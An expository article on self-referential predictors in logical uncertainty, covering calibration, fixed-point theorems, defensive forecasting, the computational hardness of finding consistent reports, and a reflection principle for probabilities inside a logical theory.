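# Self-referential predictors in logical uncertainty

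## What it means to ask a predictor about its own predictions

A self-referential predictor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about the probabilities it assigns. The subject belongs to the study of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that logic or computation settles but that the reasoner lacks the time or power to work out. It draws on mathematical logic, the theory of computation and the theory of forecasting. Most forecasts don't affect what they predict. For example, a forecast about whether a number is prime doesn't change whether it is. But when a statement is about the forecast itself, giving an answer can change which answer is correct, and for some statements any answer the predictor gives will be wrong.

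### Uncertainty without missing information

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, illustrates logical uncertainty with a bet. Two friends see a car with the licence plate 7614829. One claims that the number is composite and offers the other odds of 10 to 1. The other cannot factor a seven-digit number mentally but knows some number theory. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the whole numbers near a large N is prime, which gives roughly 0.06 here. The number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and excluding multiples of these primes multiplies the share by 2, 3/2 and 5/4 respectively, giving an estimate of 22% (about 24% without the rounding). A bet at 10 to 1 breaks even at one chance in eleven, so the friend accepts, but loses because 7614829 = 271 × 28099. Trial division by successive primes would have reached 271 at the 58th attempt.

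The digits on the plate determine the answer, so the friend had all the information from the start and lacked only computation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction using a computer whose algorithm the observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss that nobody saw, in which case the observer has to look at the coin. But if the algorithm computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, thinking for longer is enough. Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Its axioms require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every true claim about the digits of π, a reasoner who obeys the axioms must be as sure of each such claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

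Researchers disagree about which sentences can meaningfully have probabilities of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues assign them to every sentence of a formal language. Kosoy doubts that "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, because nobody knows how long a bet on it would take to settle. This doubt mostly doesn't apply to questions about a predictor with a time limit, because anyone can wait for it to stop and check what it reported.

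### Predictors and their scores

A predictor is a program that receives a question and must return a probability, or an expected value, within a limited number of steps. The Brier score is the usual measure of its accuracy. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better. The outcome of the licence plate question was 0, so a report of 0.22 scores about 0.05, and a report of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. A report of 0 would have scored perfectly, but only by luck, so the score becomes informative when averaged over many questions.

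Suppose that a share p of a large batch of questions are true, and that the predictor cannot tell them apart and reports the same q for each. Its average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared term vanishes only at q = p. Reporting the true share therefore gives the best score, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The derivation assumes that p is constant, which fails under self-reference.

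Calibration is a weaker standard than accuracy. A predictor is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are true. A predictor that gives 10% to every statement of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" is calibrated, provided sevens make up a tenth of the digits, and its average Brier score is 0.09. A faster program that computes the digits is also calibrated and scores a perfect 0. Garrabrant and colleagues add that a reasoner whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can cheat by giving 80% to some statements it is certain are true, to raise the average.

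### How a question can refer to the predictor

A predictor is a program, and a program is text, so a question can quote the predictor's own source code. A program can also contain a complete description of itself without being infinitely long, through a technique called quining. The program consists of instructions and a block of data, and the data block is a copy of the instructions. To reconstruct its full source, the program writes out the data block twice, once as instructions and once as quoted data. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing a reasoner inside its own environment, uses quining to define an agent and a toy universe that each contain the other's source code. Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide in general whether programs halt also runs a machine on its own description, as *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* recounts.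 The proof alters the supposed decider so that it loops forever whenever it would have answered "halts". When run on its own description, the altered machine halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction.

For sentences, the corresponding tool is Gödel's diagonal lemma. Suppose every formula of arithmetic has a code number, and let Q be any property of code numbers expressible in arithmetic. Let s(m) be the code of the sentence obtained by substituting the number m for the free variable in the formula with code m. Now let D(x) be the formula "s(x) has property Q", and let d be its code. Then D(d) is the sentence "s(d) has property Q", and s(d) is by definition the code of D(d). So D(d) is equivalent to the claim that its own code has property Q, and this equivalence is provable in arithmetic.

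Arithmetic can describe any computation, so Q can be the property "the predictor's report on the sentence with this code is below 0.8". The lemma then yields a sentence that is true exactly when the predictor gives it a probability below 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of these sentences, one for each day on which their predictor reports. They are probabilistic versions of the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same theory, compares them most closely to the unexpected hanging, a puzzle about a prisoner who is told he will be hanged on a day he does not expect.

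### Why the question comes up unforced

Questions about a predictor's own predictions are hard to avoid, because a predictor is usually part of the world it predicts. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a map of a road still under construction, where the building crew will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Each possible map therefore leads to a different road. A prediction can also affect the outcome when nobody is trying to prove it wrong. *FixDT*, a forum essay on decision theory, describes a news network whose forecasts of bank collapses start or prevent runs on those banks. To be accurate, the network has to account for the effect of its own forecasts.

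*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions together with everything else they observe. They do this because an agent among other agents cannot model the others properly without modelling what they expect of it. Several of the agents may also be instances of the same AI model, in which case an agent that predicts another instance is partly predicting itself.

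### The response function and three running examples

The response function f maps each possible report q to the true value of the quantity in question, or to the frequency with which the statement is true, when the predictor reports q. For the licence plate, f(q) = 0 for every q. A fixed point is a report q with f(q) = q, which means that the report is correct given that the predictor made it.

*FixDT* treats such a function as a form of calibration curve. If events to which a forecaster gives 90% happen 80% of the time, the usual advice is to say 80% instead. But if the forecast affects how often the events happen, changing it to 80% may move the frequency to 70% or 100%. The forecaster can then no longer rely on adjusting towards the observed frequency, and has to look for a fixed point, where the forecast equals the frequency that results from it.

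The definition is awkward because a deterministic predictor gives only one report to each question, so f(q) for any other q concerns something that never happens. *FixDT* accepts that this is metaphysically questionable but argues that it still makes sense in practice. The problem is mild for the three examples below because the wording of each question determines f.

| Example | The statement is true | f(q) | Fixed points |
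|---|---|---|---|
| A | with a frequency that rises with the report | 0.1 + 0.8q | 0.5 |
| B | exactly when the report is below 0.8 | 1 if q < 0.8, otherwise 0 | none |
| C | exactly when the report is above 0.5 | 1 if q > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 |

Example A can be a purely mathematical question. Suppose u is the number between 0 and 1 formed by putting a decimal point in front of a stretch of digits of π too far out for the predictor to compute. The question is whether u is below 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the predictor's report on this very question. If the digits are as patternless as they appear, then over many such stretches the statement is true with frequency f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. The report equals the frequency when q = 0.1 + 0.8q, which gives q = 0.5. A report of 0.9 leads to a frequency of 0.82, and a report of 0.82 leads to a frequency of 0.756, so repeated correction approaches 0.5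 here. Because the slope of 0.8 is below 1, a change in the report produces a smaller change in the frequency, and *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that a world that dampens the prediction's influence in this way has exactly one fixed point.

Example B is the sentence from the diagonal lemma. A report below 0.8 makes it true and any other report makes it false, so the correct report would have been 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A report of 0.79 scores about 0.04, while a report of 0.8 scores 0.64. Questions like this, where a low report makes the sentence true and a high report makes it false, are self-defeating.

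Example C is self-fulfilling. A report of 1 makes the statement true and a report of 0 makes it false, so both earn a perfect Brier score. *FixDT* compares this to magic that works only for those who believe in it, like the wall in the Harry Potter books that lets through anyone who expects to pass. A believer and a sceptic would each find what they predicted, so evidence about the wall cannot favour one over the other. The predictor therefore needs something other than evidence to choose between the two reports, and two equally competent predictors may choose differently.

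For general f, whether a fixed point exists depends on continuity, or on some substitute for it such as permission to randomise.

### Dependence on present, later and other reports

In all three examples, the truth of the claim depends on the report the predictor is giving now. A claim can instead be about a later report by the same predictor. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely it is that "you will assign probability below 80% to this claim at exactly 10am tomorrow". Tonight, answering is a difficult but ordinary forecast. Tonight's report has no effect on the claim unless it influences tomorrow's, so f is flat and a fixed point exists. At 10am, the same claim becomes example B.

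The gap in time also lets the earlier predictor assign a different probability from the later one. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if tomorrow's report on it is below 0.5. Conditional on tomorrow's report being exactly 0.5, today's probability for the sentence should be 0, since the condition makes the sentence false. Conditional on the report being extremely close to 0.5, a probability near 0.5 is reasonable, because today's predictor cannot determine on which side of 0.5 the report will fall.

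A predictor's question can also depend on its own report indirectly, through another predictor's report. Suppose Ann is asked whether Bob's report is above 0.5, and Bob is asked whether Ann's report is at most 0.5. Neither question mentions the person who answers it, yet no pair of reports is correct for both. If Ann reports 1, Bob should report 0, but then Ann should have reported 0, and Bob should have reported 1. *Embedded Agency* describes the same structure in rock-paper-scissors between players who each want to win and can predict each other better than chance. If Bob is instead asked whether Ann's report is above 0.5, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both consistent, as in example C but with two people. A fixed point here is a set of reports, one for each predictor. Meulemans and colleagues treat this consistency as a central problem for agents that learn alongside each other, since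 each agent's forecast includes the others' forecasts of it, and so on without end.

An exact copy of a deterministic predictor gives the same report as the original on the same question, so asking the predictor about its copy's report is the same as asking about its own present report.

### Why self-simulation does not settle it

A predictor that has its own source code might try to run that code on the question, apply f to the resulting report and return the result. But the inner run reaches the same instruction and starts another run, and so on. If the procedure finished in T steps, those steps would have to include a complete T-step run plus at least one more step, which is impossible for any finite T. *Embedded Agency* describes this loop between two agents that each run the other to see what it will do. *Undecidability everywhere?* describes it for a single observer and notes that Popper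 called it the paradox of Tristram Shandy, after the fictional narrator who writes his life story more slowly than he lives it. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* reaches the related conclusion that every universal predictor is too slow for some predictions about itself.

The regress and the contradiction in example B are different obstacles, although discussions often conflate them. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* proves that no physical computer is predictable to itself, because a computer cannot give the opposite of its prediction as its prediction. Extra speed does not remove this contradiction. An outside machine fast enough to compute the predictor's report can then easily settle example B, but the predictor cannot. In examples A and C, correct reports exist, but simulation fails to find them. A line of algebra finds the 0.5 in example A because the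 predictor solves for q instead of running itself. This method requires f in a form that the predictor can manipulate, which is rarely available for a question about a complicated world.

One repair is to make the chain of simulations stop at random. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes programs that simulate each other but, with some small probability, act without simulating, so that the process ends. If that probability is one in ten, a chain averages ten runs. This has a drawback for self-prediction, because each inner run makes its own random choices and its report may differ from the outer run's. In example B, applying f to the inner run's report always gives 0 or 1. The sentence is false if the outer predictor then reports 1 and true if it reports 0, so the predictor gets the worst possible Brier score except when it skips the simulation.

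A predictor can also end the regress by consulting a faster, approximate model of itself. Suppose this model, M, returns 0.6 on example B. A report of 0.6 would make the sentence true, so the predictor reports 1, which makes the sentence false. M may have imitated the predictor reasonably well as it was before it consulted M, but the question is about the report of the predictor that consults M, which is a different program. M therefore only estimates what a similar program would have reported.

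Sometimes the neighbouring question is close enough. In example A, an error of 0.05 in the imitation shifts the estimated frequency by only 0.04. But in examples B and C, an error of any size can reverse the answer if the report is near the threshold. Estimating how reliable M is requires the predictor to assign a probability to the output of its own computation before that computation finishes, which is also a problem of logical uncertainty.

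In the forum exchange *World-models containing self-models*, one contributor calculated that a predictor takes about 2^l · t steps in total if it tries every hypothesis of up to l bits and runs each for up to t steps. A hypothesis that describes a world containing the predictor has only t steps to predict the result of that whole computation. With l = 20, the computation takes about a million times as many steps as the hypothesis has, so the hypothesis has to estimate an output that it cannot compute.

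## When a consistent answer exists, and what it costs to find

The construction behind example B can also ruin a forecaster's whole record, and it works against every deterministic forecaster that a computer can run.

### The sequence that does the opposite

A program reads the weather record so far and reports a probability of rain for the next day. We can build a weather sequence by running the program each day and doing the opposite: it rains if the reported probability is below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise. The sequence is computable because the program is, so anyone who knows how it was built can predict every day. The program, however, is off by at least 0.5 every day, and its errors don't cancel within either the rainy days or the dry days. At least one of these two groups is infinite, and within that group the average reported probability stays at least 0.5 away from the frequency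 of rain. Each day is a copy of example B with the threshold moved to 0.5.

The argument dates from 1985. In 1982, Dawid had proved that a Bayesian forecaster, who starts with a probability distribution over all weather sequences and updates it on each day's weather, is certain of being calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any such forecaster would be calibrated on every sequence, and Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. In Oakes's version, it rains with probability f(x) after a forecast of x, where f has no fixed point. One such function is f(x) = x + 1/2 for x ≤ 1/2 and f(x) = 1 − x for x > 1/2. Among the days with forecast x, the frequency of rain tends to f(x), which is not x. Dawid's published comment on the paper gave the deterministic sequence.

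How much this matters depends on how often such sequences turn up. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* reports Schervish's result that uncountably many sequences each defeat every computable forecaster. Dawid replied that any computable Bayesian forecaster assigns the set of these sequences a probability of zero. Belot shows that they are nevertheless typical in the topological sense. He imagines two players who build a sequence by taking turns to append finite blocks of days. Whatever the sequence so far, the second player can append contrary days until the average error on the low-forecast days reaches 0.25 or the average error on the high-forecast days falls below −0.25, and can do so again on every later turn. Neither notion of size determines how often a predictor will meet such sequences in practice. There is no sign that the digits of π run contrary to anyone's forecasts, but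 a question that quotes a predictor's source code can be written to contradict that predictor's forecasts.

A physical device can also falsify any prediction it receives. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red and a green light that takes in a prediction of its next flash and shows the other colour. Popper and Scriven had raised the puzzle decades earlier as a limit on prediction in a deterministic world. Neither more knowledge of the past nor more speed helps the predictor if the prediction has to enter the box before the light comes on. Keeping the prediction in a sealed envelope avoids the problem, but this doesn't work when the question is about the predictor's own report, because the answer then depends on what it reports.

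### What the fixed-point theorems require

The response function jumps in all of these cases. In example B, f(q) − q is just over 0.2 when q is slightly below 0.8 and −0.8 at q = 0.8, so it changes sign without passing through zero. If f is continuous, f(q) − q cannot skip zero in this way. Because frequencies lie between 0 and 1, f(q) − q is at least 0 at q = 0 and at most 0 at q = 1, so it must equal 0 at some q from 0 to 1.

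Brouwer's theorem of 1912 extends this to any number of dimensions: a continuous function from a compact convex set into itself has a fixed point. In a space of finitely many dimensions, compact means closed and bounded, and convex means that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each condition excludes a particular kind of failure:

- Without compactness, the fixed point may be missing from the set. If a predictor may report any probability except 1, then f(q) = (1 + q)/2 has no fixed point, because the only candidate is 1.
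- Without convexity, there may be no intermediate report to retreat to. Ismael's box accepts only "red" or "green", and swapping two points leaves neither in place.
- Without continuity, f can jump over the line where report and frequency agree, as in example B.

One way to repair example B is to smooth it. Let the sentence be true with probability 1 for reports up to 0.79 and probability 0 for reports from 0.81, with the probability falling linearly in between. In that interval f(q) = (0.81 − q)/0.02, which equals q at q = 0.81/1.02, or about 0.794. The convexity condition matters in practice because a predictor that rounds to whole percentages can't report this value. The closest it can come to consistency is to report 0.79, where the frequency is 1 and the gap is 0.21. At 0.80 the frequency is 0.5 and the gap is 0.30.

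Kakutani's theorem of 1941 keeps the jump but fills in the values between its two sides. It replaces f with a map F that assigns to each report a set of permitted values, and a fixed point is a report q that belongs to F(q). The set of reports must again be compact and convex, every F(q) must be non-empty and convex, and F must have a closed graph. The last condition means that if reports approach q, and permitted values at those reports approach v, then v is permitted at q. Example B as originally worded fails this condition, because reports of 0.79, 0.799 and so on approach 0.8 and all have the value 1, but the only value at 0.8 is 0. Permitting both 0 and 1 at 0.8 closes the graph but still gives no fixed point, since 0.8 is neither of them. The set of permitted values at 0.8 must also be convex, so it has to contain every value from 0 to 1, including 0.8, which makes 0.8 a fixed point.

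The filled-in question differs slightly from example B because its sentence must be true with probability 0.8 when the report is exactly 0.8, which requires randomising at the threshold. The same repair works for Ann and Bob. Ann is asked whether Bob's report is above 0.5, and Bob is asked whether Ann's is at most 0.5. If each may report any value when the other reports exactly 0.5, the only consistent pair is (0.5, 0.5).

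A predictor that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a language gives infinitely many reports. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem covers this case by keeping Kakutani's conditions but letting the set lie in any locally convex Hausdorff topological vector space (Hausdorff means that distinct points can be separated). This includes spaces of infinite lists of numbers. Infinite lists of probabilities form a compact set if two lists count as close when they nearly agree on some large finite selection of entries. Under this definition, a continuous response can depend noticeably on only finitely many reports. The answer to "are infinitely many of my reports above 0.5?" is not continuous, because changing finitely many reports never affects it. Filling in its jumps would mean permitting every value at every list, so the theorem would apply but would not be useful.

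Social scientists were the first to use the continuous case. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing on elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing on economic forecasts such as prices, argued against the view that people's reactions make correct public forecasts impossible. If the outcome responds continuously to the published forecast, some forecast comes true. Suppose 58% of voters intend to support a candidate, and each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50% costs the candidate 0.2 points because supporters relax. Publishing 58% produces 56.4%, but publishing 56.7% produces 56.7%. A real electorate has a finite number of voters, so its response moves in steps, but the resulting error is small. If no step is higher than δ, some forecast is within δ of its own outcome, because f(q) − q can skip over zero by at most δ. The response in Example B has a single step of height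 1, so the bound is uninformative there.

### Hiding the report behind a random draw

The contrary sequence works only if the weather is chosen after the report is known. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster that draws its reports at random can be calibrated on any sequence. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the adversary in this setting as seeing everything the forecaster does except the outcome of its random draws.

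A simple procedure shows why this works. The forecaster reports only the values 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. For each value c, it keeps a running total G(c) of the outcome minus c over all past days when it reported c. A positive total means reports of c have been too low. G(0) cannot be negative and G(1) cannot be positive, so either some total is zero or there are two neighbouring values c and c′ = c + 1/N with G(c) > 0 > G(c′). If a total is zero, the forecaster reports that value. Otherwise, it reports c with probability |G(c′)| / (G(c) + |G(c′)|) and c′ with the remaining probability.

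To see the effect, measure the record by the sum of the squared totals. A report r followed by an outcome y changes this sum by 2G(r)(y − r) + (y − r)². The last term is at most 1 per day, which is too small to matter in the long run. Write w for G(c)|G(c′)| / (G(c) + |G(c′)|). The expected value of the first term is then

2w(y − c) − 2w(y − c′) = 2w/N.

The outcome y has dropped out, so an adversary gains nothing from its choice of y, and a fine grid makes the remaining term small. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, call this principle forecast hedging and derive the main calibration results from it. They remark that "forecasting" is a misnomer for such a procedure, because it does not predict what will happen tomorrow and only makes new errors offset old ones.

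The cancellation requires the same y in both terms. If the adversary sees the draw, it can choose rain after c and no rain after c′, and both totals move further from zero. This limits what randomising can do for self-reference, because the sentence in example B is about the report the predictor actually gives and so depends on the draw. Suppose the predictor reports 0.79 with probability x and 0.81 otherwise. The sentence is true exactly when the draw is 0.79, so it is true with probability x, while the average report is 0.81 − 0.02x. These are equal when x = 0.81/1.02, which is the fixed point of the smoothed example. The values match because choosing at random between 0.79 and 0.81 replaces the step with the same slope as the smoothing did.

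So the average report is right, but the sentence was always true after a report of 0.79 and never after a report of 0.81. The predictor is also less accurate than one that always reports 0.79. Its average Brier score is about 0.17, compared with about 0.04 for the constant predictor, even though the constant predictor is badly miscalibrated.

Even when the random draw stays hidden, calibration improves slowly. Gupta and Ramdas prove that the calibration error of randomised forecasters can in general fall no faster than in proportion to 1/√T over T days, so cutting the error tenfold takes at least a hundred times as many days. Their alternative uses no randomness. The forecaster names a narrow interval, and the endpoint nearer to the outcome counts as the forecast.

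### Judging nearby reports together

A forecaster can instead make one public report a day if the people who judge its record have to treat nearby reports similarly. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) models this as a betting game. Each day a sceptic announces a continuous function S that gives a stake for every possible report. The forecaster then reports p, the outcome y follows, and the sceptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p). The forecaster looks for a p with S(p) = 0, so that no money changes hands. If there is none, S must be positive everywhere or negative everywhere, because it is continuous. The forecaster reports 1 if S is positive and 0 if it is negative, and the sceptic cannot win either bet. The sceptic's capital therefore never grows, even if whoever chooses the outcome has already seen the report.

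The guarantee becomes useful when the sceptic bets on past errors. In the version that Vovk and colleagues tested, called K29, the stake at p is the sum over earlier days i of

exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/4σ²) · (yᵢ − pᵢ),

which is positive if earlier reports near p were too low. Finding a zero took ten rounds of bisection a day. On 1,000 random bits the reports were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of a 1 from the share of 1s so far. When the authors added 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones, K29 moved down fairly quickly after the first change and started back up after the second, with a pause near 0.5.

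When a defensive forecaster with sufficiently narrow tests faces the contrary sequence, its reports converge to 0.5. Each report is still wrong by about 0.5, but the reports are so close to the threshold that no continuous test can separate those just below it from those just above. If every day's question is example B, the reports gather around 0.8 in the same way, with about four in five of them just below 0.8.

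Vovk (2006) calls continuity and randomness two natural "cheats" in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*. He defends continuity by citing Brouwer's principle that computable functions are always continuous. A program that receives a real number digit by digit cannot in general decide whether the number is below 0.8, because the digits read so far, such as 0.7999, may leave the answer open. This defence is weaker for a predictor whose reports are finite strings. A program can compare a finite decimal with 0.8 exactly, so example B is computable, and restricting the tests to continuous ones is a real concession.

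The two cheats are also closely related. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derives the randomised result from the continuous one by smoothing the sceptic's bets until they are continuous. The forecaster then picks at random from a few reports, which it can make arbitrarily close together. Two reports are enough for a yes-or-no question. Vovk credits the continuous theorem to Levin in 1976.

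Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, show that the concession can hide large errors. Suppose a forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. It rained on 5% of the first group of days and 80% of the second, but these errors disappear in a test that groups nearby forecasts, because it rained on 30% of all 300 days. They call passing this weaker test smooth calibration, and they prove that a deterministic forecaster can guarantee it while remembering only a fixed number of past days. This holds even if the forecasts are "leaky", meaning that the adversary may see each one before acting. In a later paper, they argue that the loss is small for a user whose decisions change continuously with the forecast, but this does not protect someone who carries an umbrella only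 when the forecast exceeds 30%.

These guarantees all concern long averages, so they don't help a predictor that meets example B once and is wrong. A stronger result holds when the question is continuous as well as the test. Foster and Hart show that if the same continuous response function g governs every day, a smoothly calibrated leaky forecaster must spend most days near a fixed point of g. Because g is continuous, days with similar forecasts have similar frequencies, so there are no opposite errors to cancel.

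Even a good long-run record covers only the reports that the forecaster actually made. Vovk gives the example of someone who must choose 0 or 1 each day and believes that nature always plays 0, when nature actually copies the choice. The person loses 1 if both play 0, nothing if both play 1, and 2 if they differ. Because of the belief, the person chooses 0, and nature then plays 0 too, which confirms the belief. The forecast is right every day, but the person never discovers that choosing 1 would lose nothing.

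### Searching for the fixed point of one question

Proving that a fixed point exists does not find it. The obvious way to find it is to correct the report repeatedly, which approaches 0.5 in example A. Starting from 0, the reports are 0.1, 0.18, 0.244, 0.2952 and so on. Each round multiplies the distance to 0.5 by 0.8, so the distance falls below 0.01 after 18 rounds.

The same method fails on the smoothed version of example B. Starting from 0, it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Starting close to the answer does not help, because the slope of −50 multiplies a small error by 50 each round. From 0.794, the method goes to 0.8, then 0.5, then 1, then 0. Moving only part of the way towards the new value each round can fix this, but the fraction has to suit the slope. With a fraction of 1/51, the search from 0 takes 80 rounds, nearly all of them to reach 0.79.

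Bisection does much better. The frequency is above the report when the report is 0 and below it when the report is 1, so a fixed point lies in between. At 0.5 and then 0.75, the frequency is 1, so the search keeps the upper half each time. At 0.875 the frequency is 0, so the search keeps the interval from 0.75 to 0.875. Twelve halvings leave an interval about 0.00024 wide. Its midpoint is within 0.00013 of the fixed point, which makes the gap between report and frequency less than 0.01. Making f a thousand times steeper requires only about ten more halvings.

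Like the algebra that solves example A, bisection avoids the regress of self-simulation. It needs a way to evaluate f at reports the predictor will not give, and enough time to do so repeatedly. If one evaluation takes t steps and the predictor has T, it can make at most T/t evaluations. A dozen are enough for the smoothed example, provided each takes well under a twelfth of the predictor's time.

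### Many linked questions

When questions depend on each other's answers, the predictor has to find all the reports together, and bisection no longer works. Bisection works for a single report q because the sign of f(q) − q shows which side of q must contain a fixed point. With two reports, f moves a trial point in some direction in the plane, and that direction does not show which half of the square contains a fixed point.

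Following a path always works. The method is easiest to picture for one question with three possible answers, where the report is a point in a triangle. The triangle is divided into many small ones, and each vertex is labeled with an answer whose reported probability is above zero and which f does not raise. Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result from 1928, guarantees that some small triangle has all three labels. Within that triangle, f raises none of the three probabilities by much. Since they add up to 1, f cannot lower any by much either, so the triangle's points are nearly fixed. The search for such a triangle enters from the boundary through a side whose ends are labeled 1 and 2. If the third vertex is labeled 3, the search is over. Otherwise the triangle has exactly one other side with labels 1 and 2, and the path leaves through it. The path never revisits a triangle, and since the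 number of entrances on the boundary is odd, at least one path ends inside. But it may pass through a large share of the small triangles first.

Papadimitriou defined the complexity class PPAD in 1994 to capture searches of this kind. Its problems reduce to finding the end of a path in a directed graph that may have exponentially many nodes, where a short program computes the neighbours of any node. Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point is PPAD-complete, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. These include finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Researchers widely believe no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

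Unconditional results exist for algorithms that learn about f only by evaluating it. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that the number of evaluations can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Chen and Deng later showed that for a fixed number d of linked reports, with d at least 2, the worst-case number of evaluations grows in proportion to (1/ε)^(d−1), where ε is the permitted error. Ignoring the constant factor, an error of 0.01 requires about 100 evaluations in the worst case for two reports and 10^18 for ten. Bisection on a single report takes about seven if f is not too steep.

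The difficulty carries over to forecasters that only need to be right in the long run. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, use a deterministic forecaster to solve two-player games. The forecaster predicts the players' joint move. Each round, the procedure draws each player's move from a smoothed best response to the forecast of the other's move, then gives the result to the forecaster. If the forecaster becomes calibrated under continuous tests, its forecast from a randomly chosen round is probably close to a fixed point of these best responses, which yields an approximate Nash equilibrium. So if a forecaster could bring its error down to some fixed power of ε in total time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of possible outcomes, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. The result concerns forecasts over many outcomes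 and does not apply to yes-or-no forecasts, for which a daily bisection is enough.

These results concern the worst case, and many systems of linked questions are easy even for a predictor with limited time. Suppose that moving all the reports by at most some amount moves every frequency by at most 0.8 times that amount. Repeated correction then shrinks the largest error by at least a fifth each round, so 18 rounds cut it by more than 98%, whether there are ten questions or ten million, although each round takes more computation when there are more questions. The bounds on evaluations also do not apply to a predictor that can read the formula for f and solve it algebraically. But if PPAD is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient predictor can find a consistent set of answers to every system of continuous questions. On the hard systems, it will run out of time and give noticeably wrong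 reports, even though correct ones exist.

A predictor without a time limit can search through all candidate answers at any finite precision. Garrabrant and colleagues' predictor does this each day when its market maker looks for prices that leave the traders almost no profit. Even without a time limit, a predictor may be unable to compute an exact answer. Orevkov in 1963 and Baigger in 1985 constructed computable continuous maps of the square into itself that have no computable fixed point, so no program can print the coordinates of an exact solution to arbitrary precision. This cannot happen when the predictor makes only a single report, because every computable continuous function from the interval to itself has a computable fixed point.

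## Probabilities that describe themselves inside a logical theory

A system that assigns a probability to every sentence of a language, including sentences about those probabilities, has to answer infinitely many questions at once, and the answers depend on each other. The fixed-point theorem for infinite lists of reports covers this case, but only if the system is allowed to be very slightly unsure of its own probabilities. This allowance is needed because of a theorem about truth.

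### Tarski's theorem and the liar

Tarski's theorem of 1936 states that no language able to express arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. Such a definition would be a formula True(x) that holds for exactly the codes of the true sentences, so any sentence φ would be true exactly when True(φ) holds. (Inside a formula, φ stands for the code of φ.) But the diagonal lemma, applied to "not True", gives a sentence λ that is true exactly when True(λ) fails, which contradicts the definition.

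Arithmetic can define weaker predicates, such as provability. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) note in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that, for any fixed n, arithmetic can also define truth for sentences with at most n alternations of "for all" and "there exists". The liar sentence built from such a truth definition is not among the sentences it covers.

Logicians usually respond to Tarski's theorem in one of two ways. They either define truth for each language in a richer one or accept that sentences like λ are neither true nor false. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a third response, which they had developed at a workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes it as a "loophole" in the theorem. One objection to the second response,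 given in an excerpt from the draft that MIRI published, is that it leaves an unlimited number of sentences undefined, with no predicate in the language to identify them. The third response instead gives every sentence a probability, and the language contains a symbol for the function that assigns these probabilities.

### The reflection principle

Let T be a consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A model of T is a structure in which all of T's axioms are true. Let P be the function that gives the actual probabilities, and let Pr be the symbol for P inside the language. P must be coherent, which means that there is a probability measure on the models of T under which each P(φ) is the total probability of the models where φ is true. Logically equivalent sentences then have equal probabilities, and every theorem of T has probability 1.

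Coherence alone doesn't connect Pr with P. A coherent P could give φ probability 1 and still be certain that Pr(φ) = 0. Example B shows that no coherent P can meet the obvious extra requirement, that P be certain that a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b whenever a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, for every closed interval [a, b]. Let G be the sentence equivalent to "Pr(G) < 0.8". If P(G) is at least 0.8, it lies between 0.8 and 1, so P is certain that Pr(G) is at least 0.8. P is then certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0, a contradiction. If P(G) is less than 0.8, it lies between 0 and some c below 0.8, so P is certain that Pr(G) is at most c. P is then certain that G is true, so P(G) = 1, which is also a contradiction.

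The reflection principle uses strict inequalities instead. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

The endpoints may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the principle also covers probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The difference matters only when P(φ) falls exactly on a threshold. Every open interval around 0.8 contains numbers on both sides of it, so a system with P(G) = 0.8 can assign probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is within a millionth of 0.8 without assigning probability 1 to either side.

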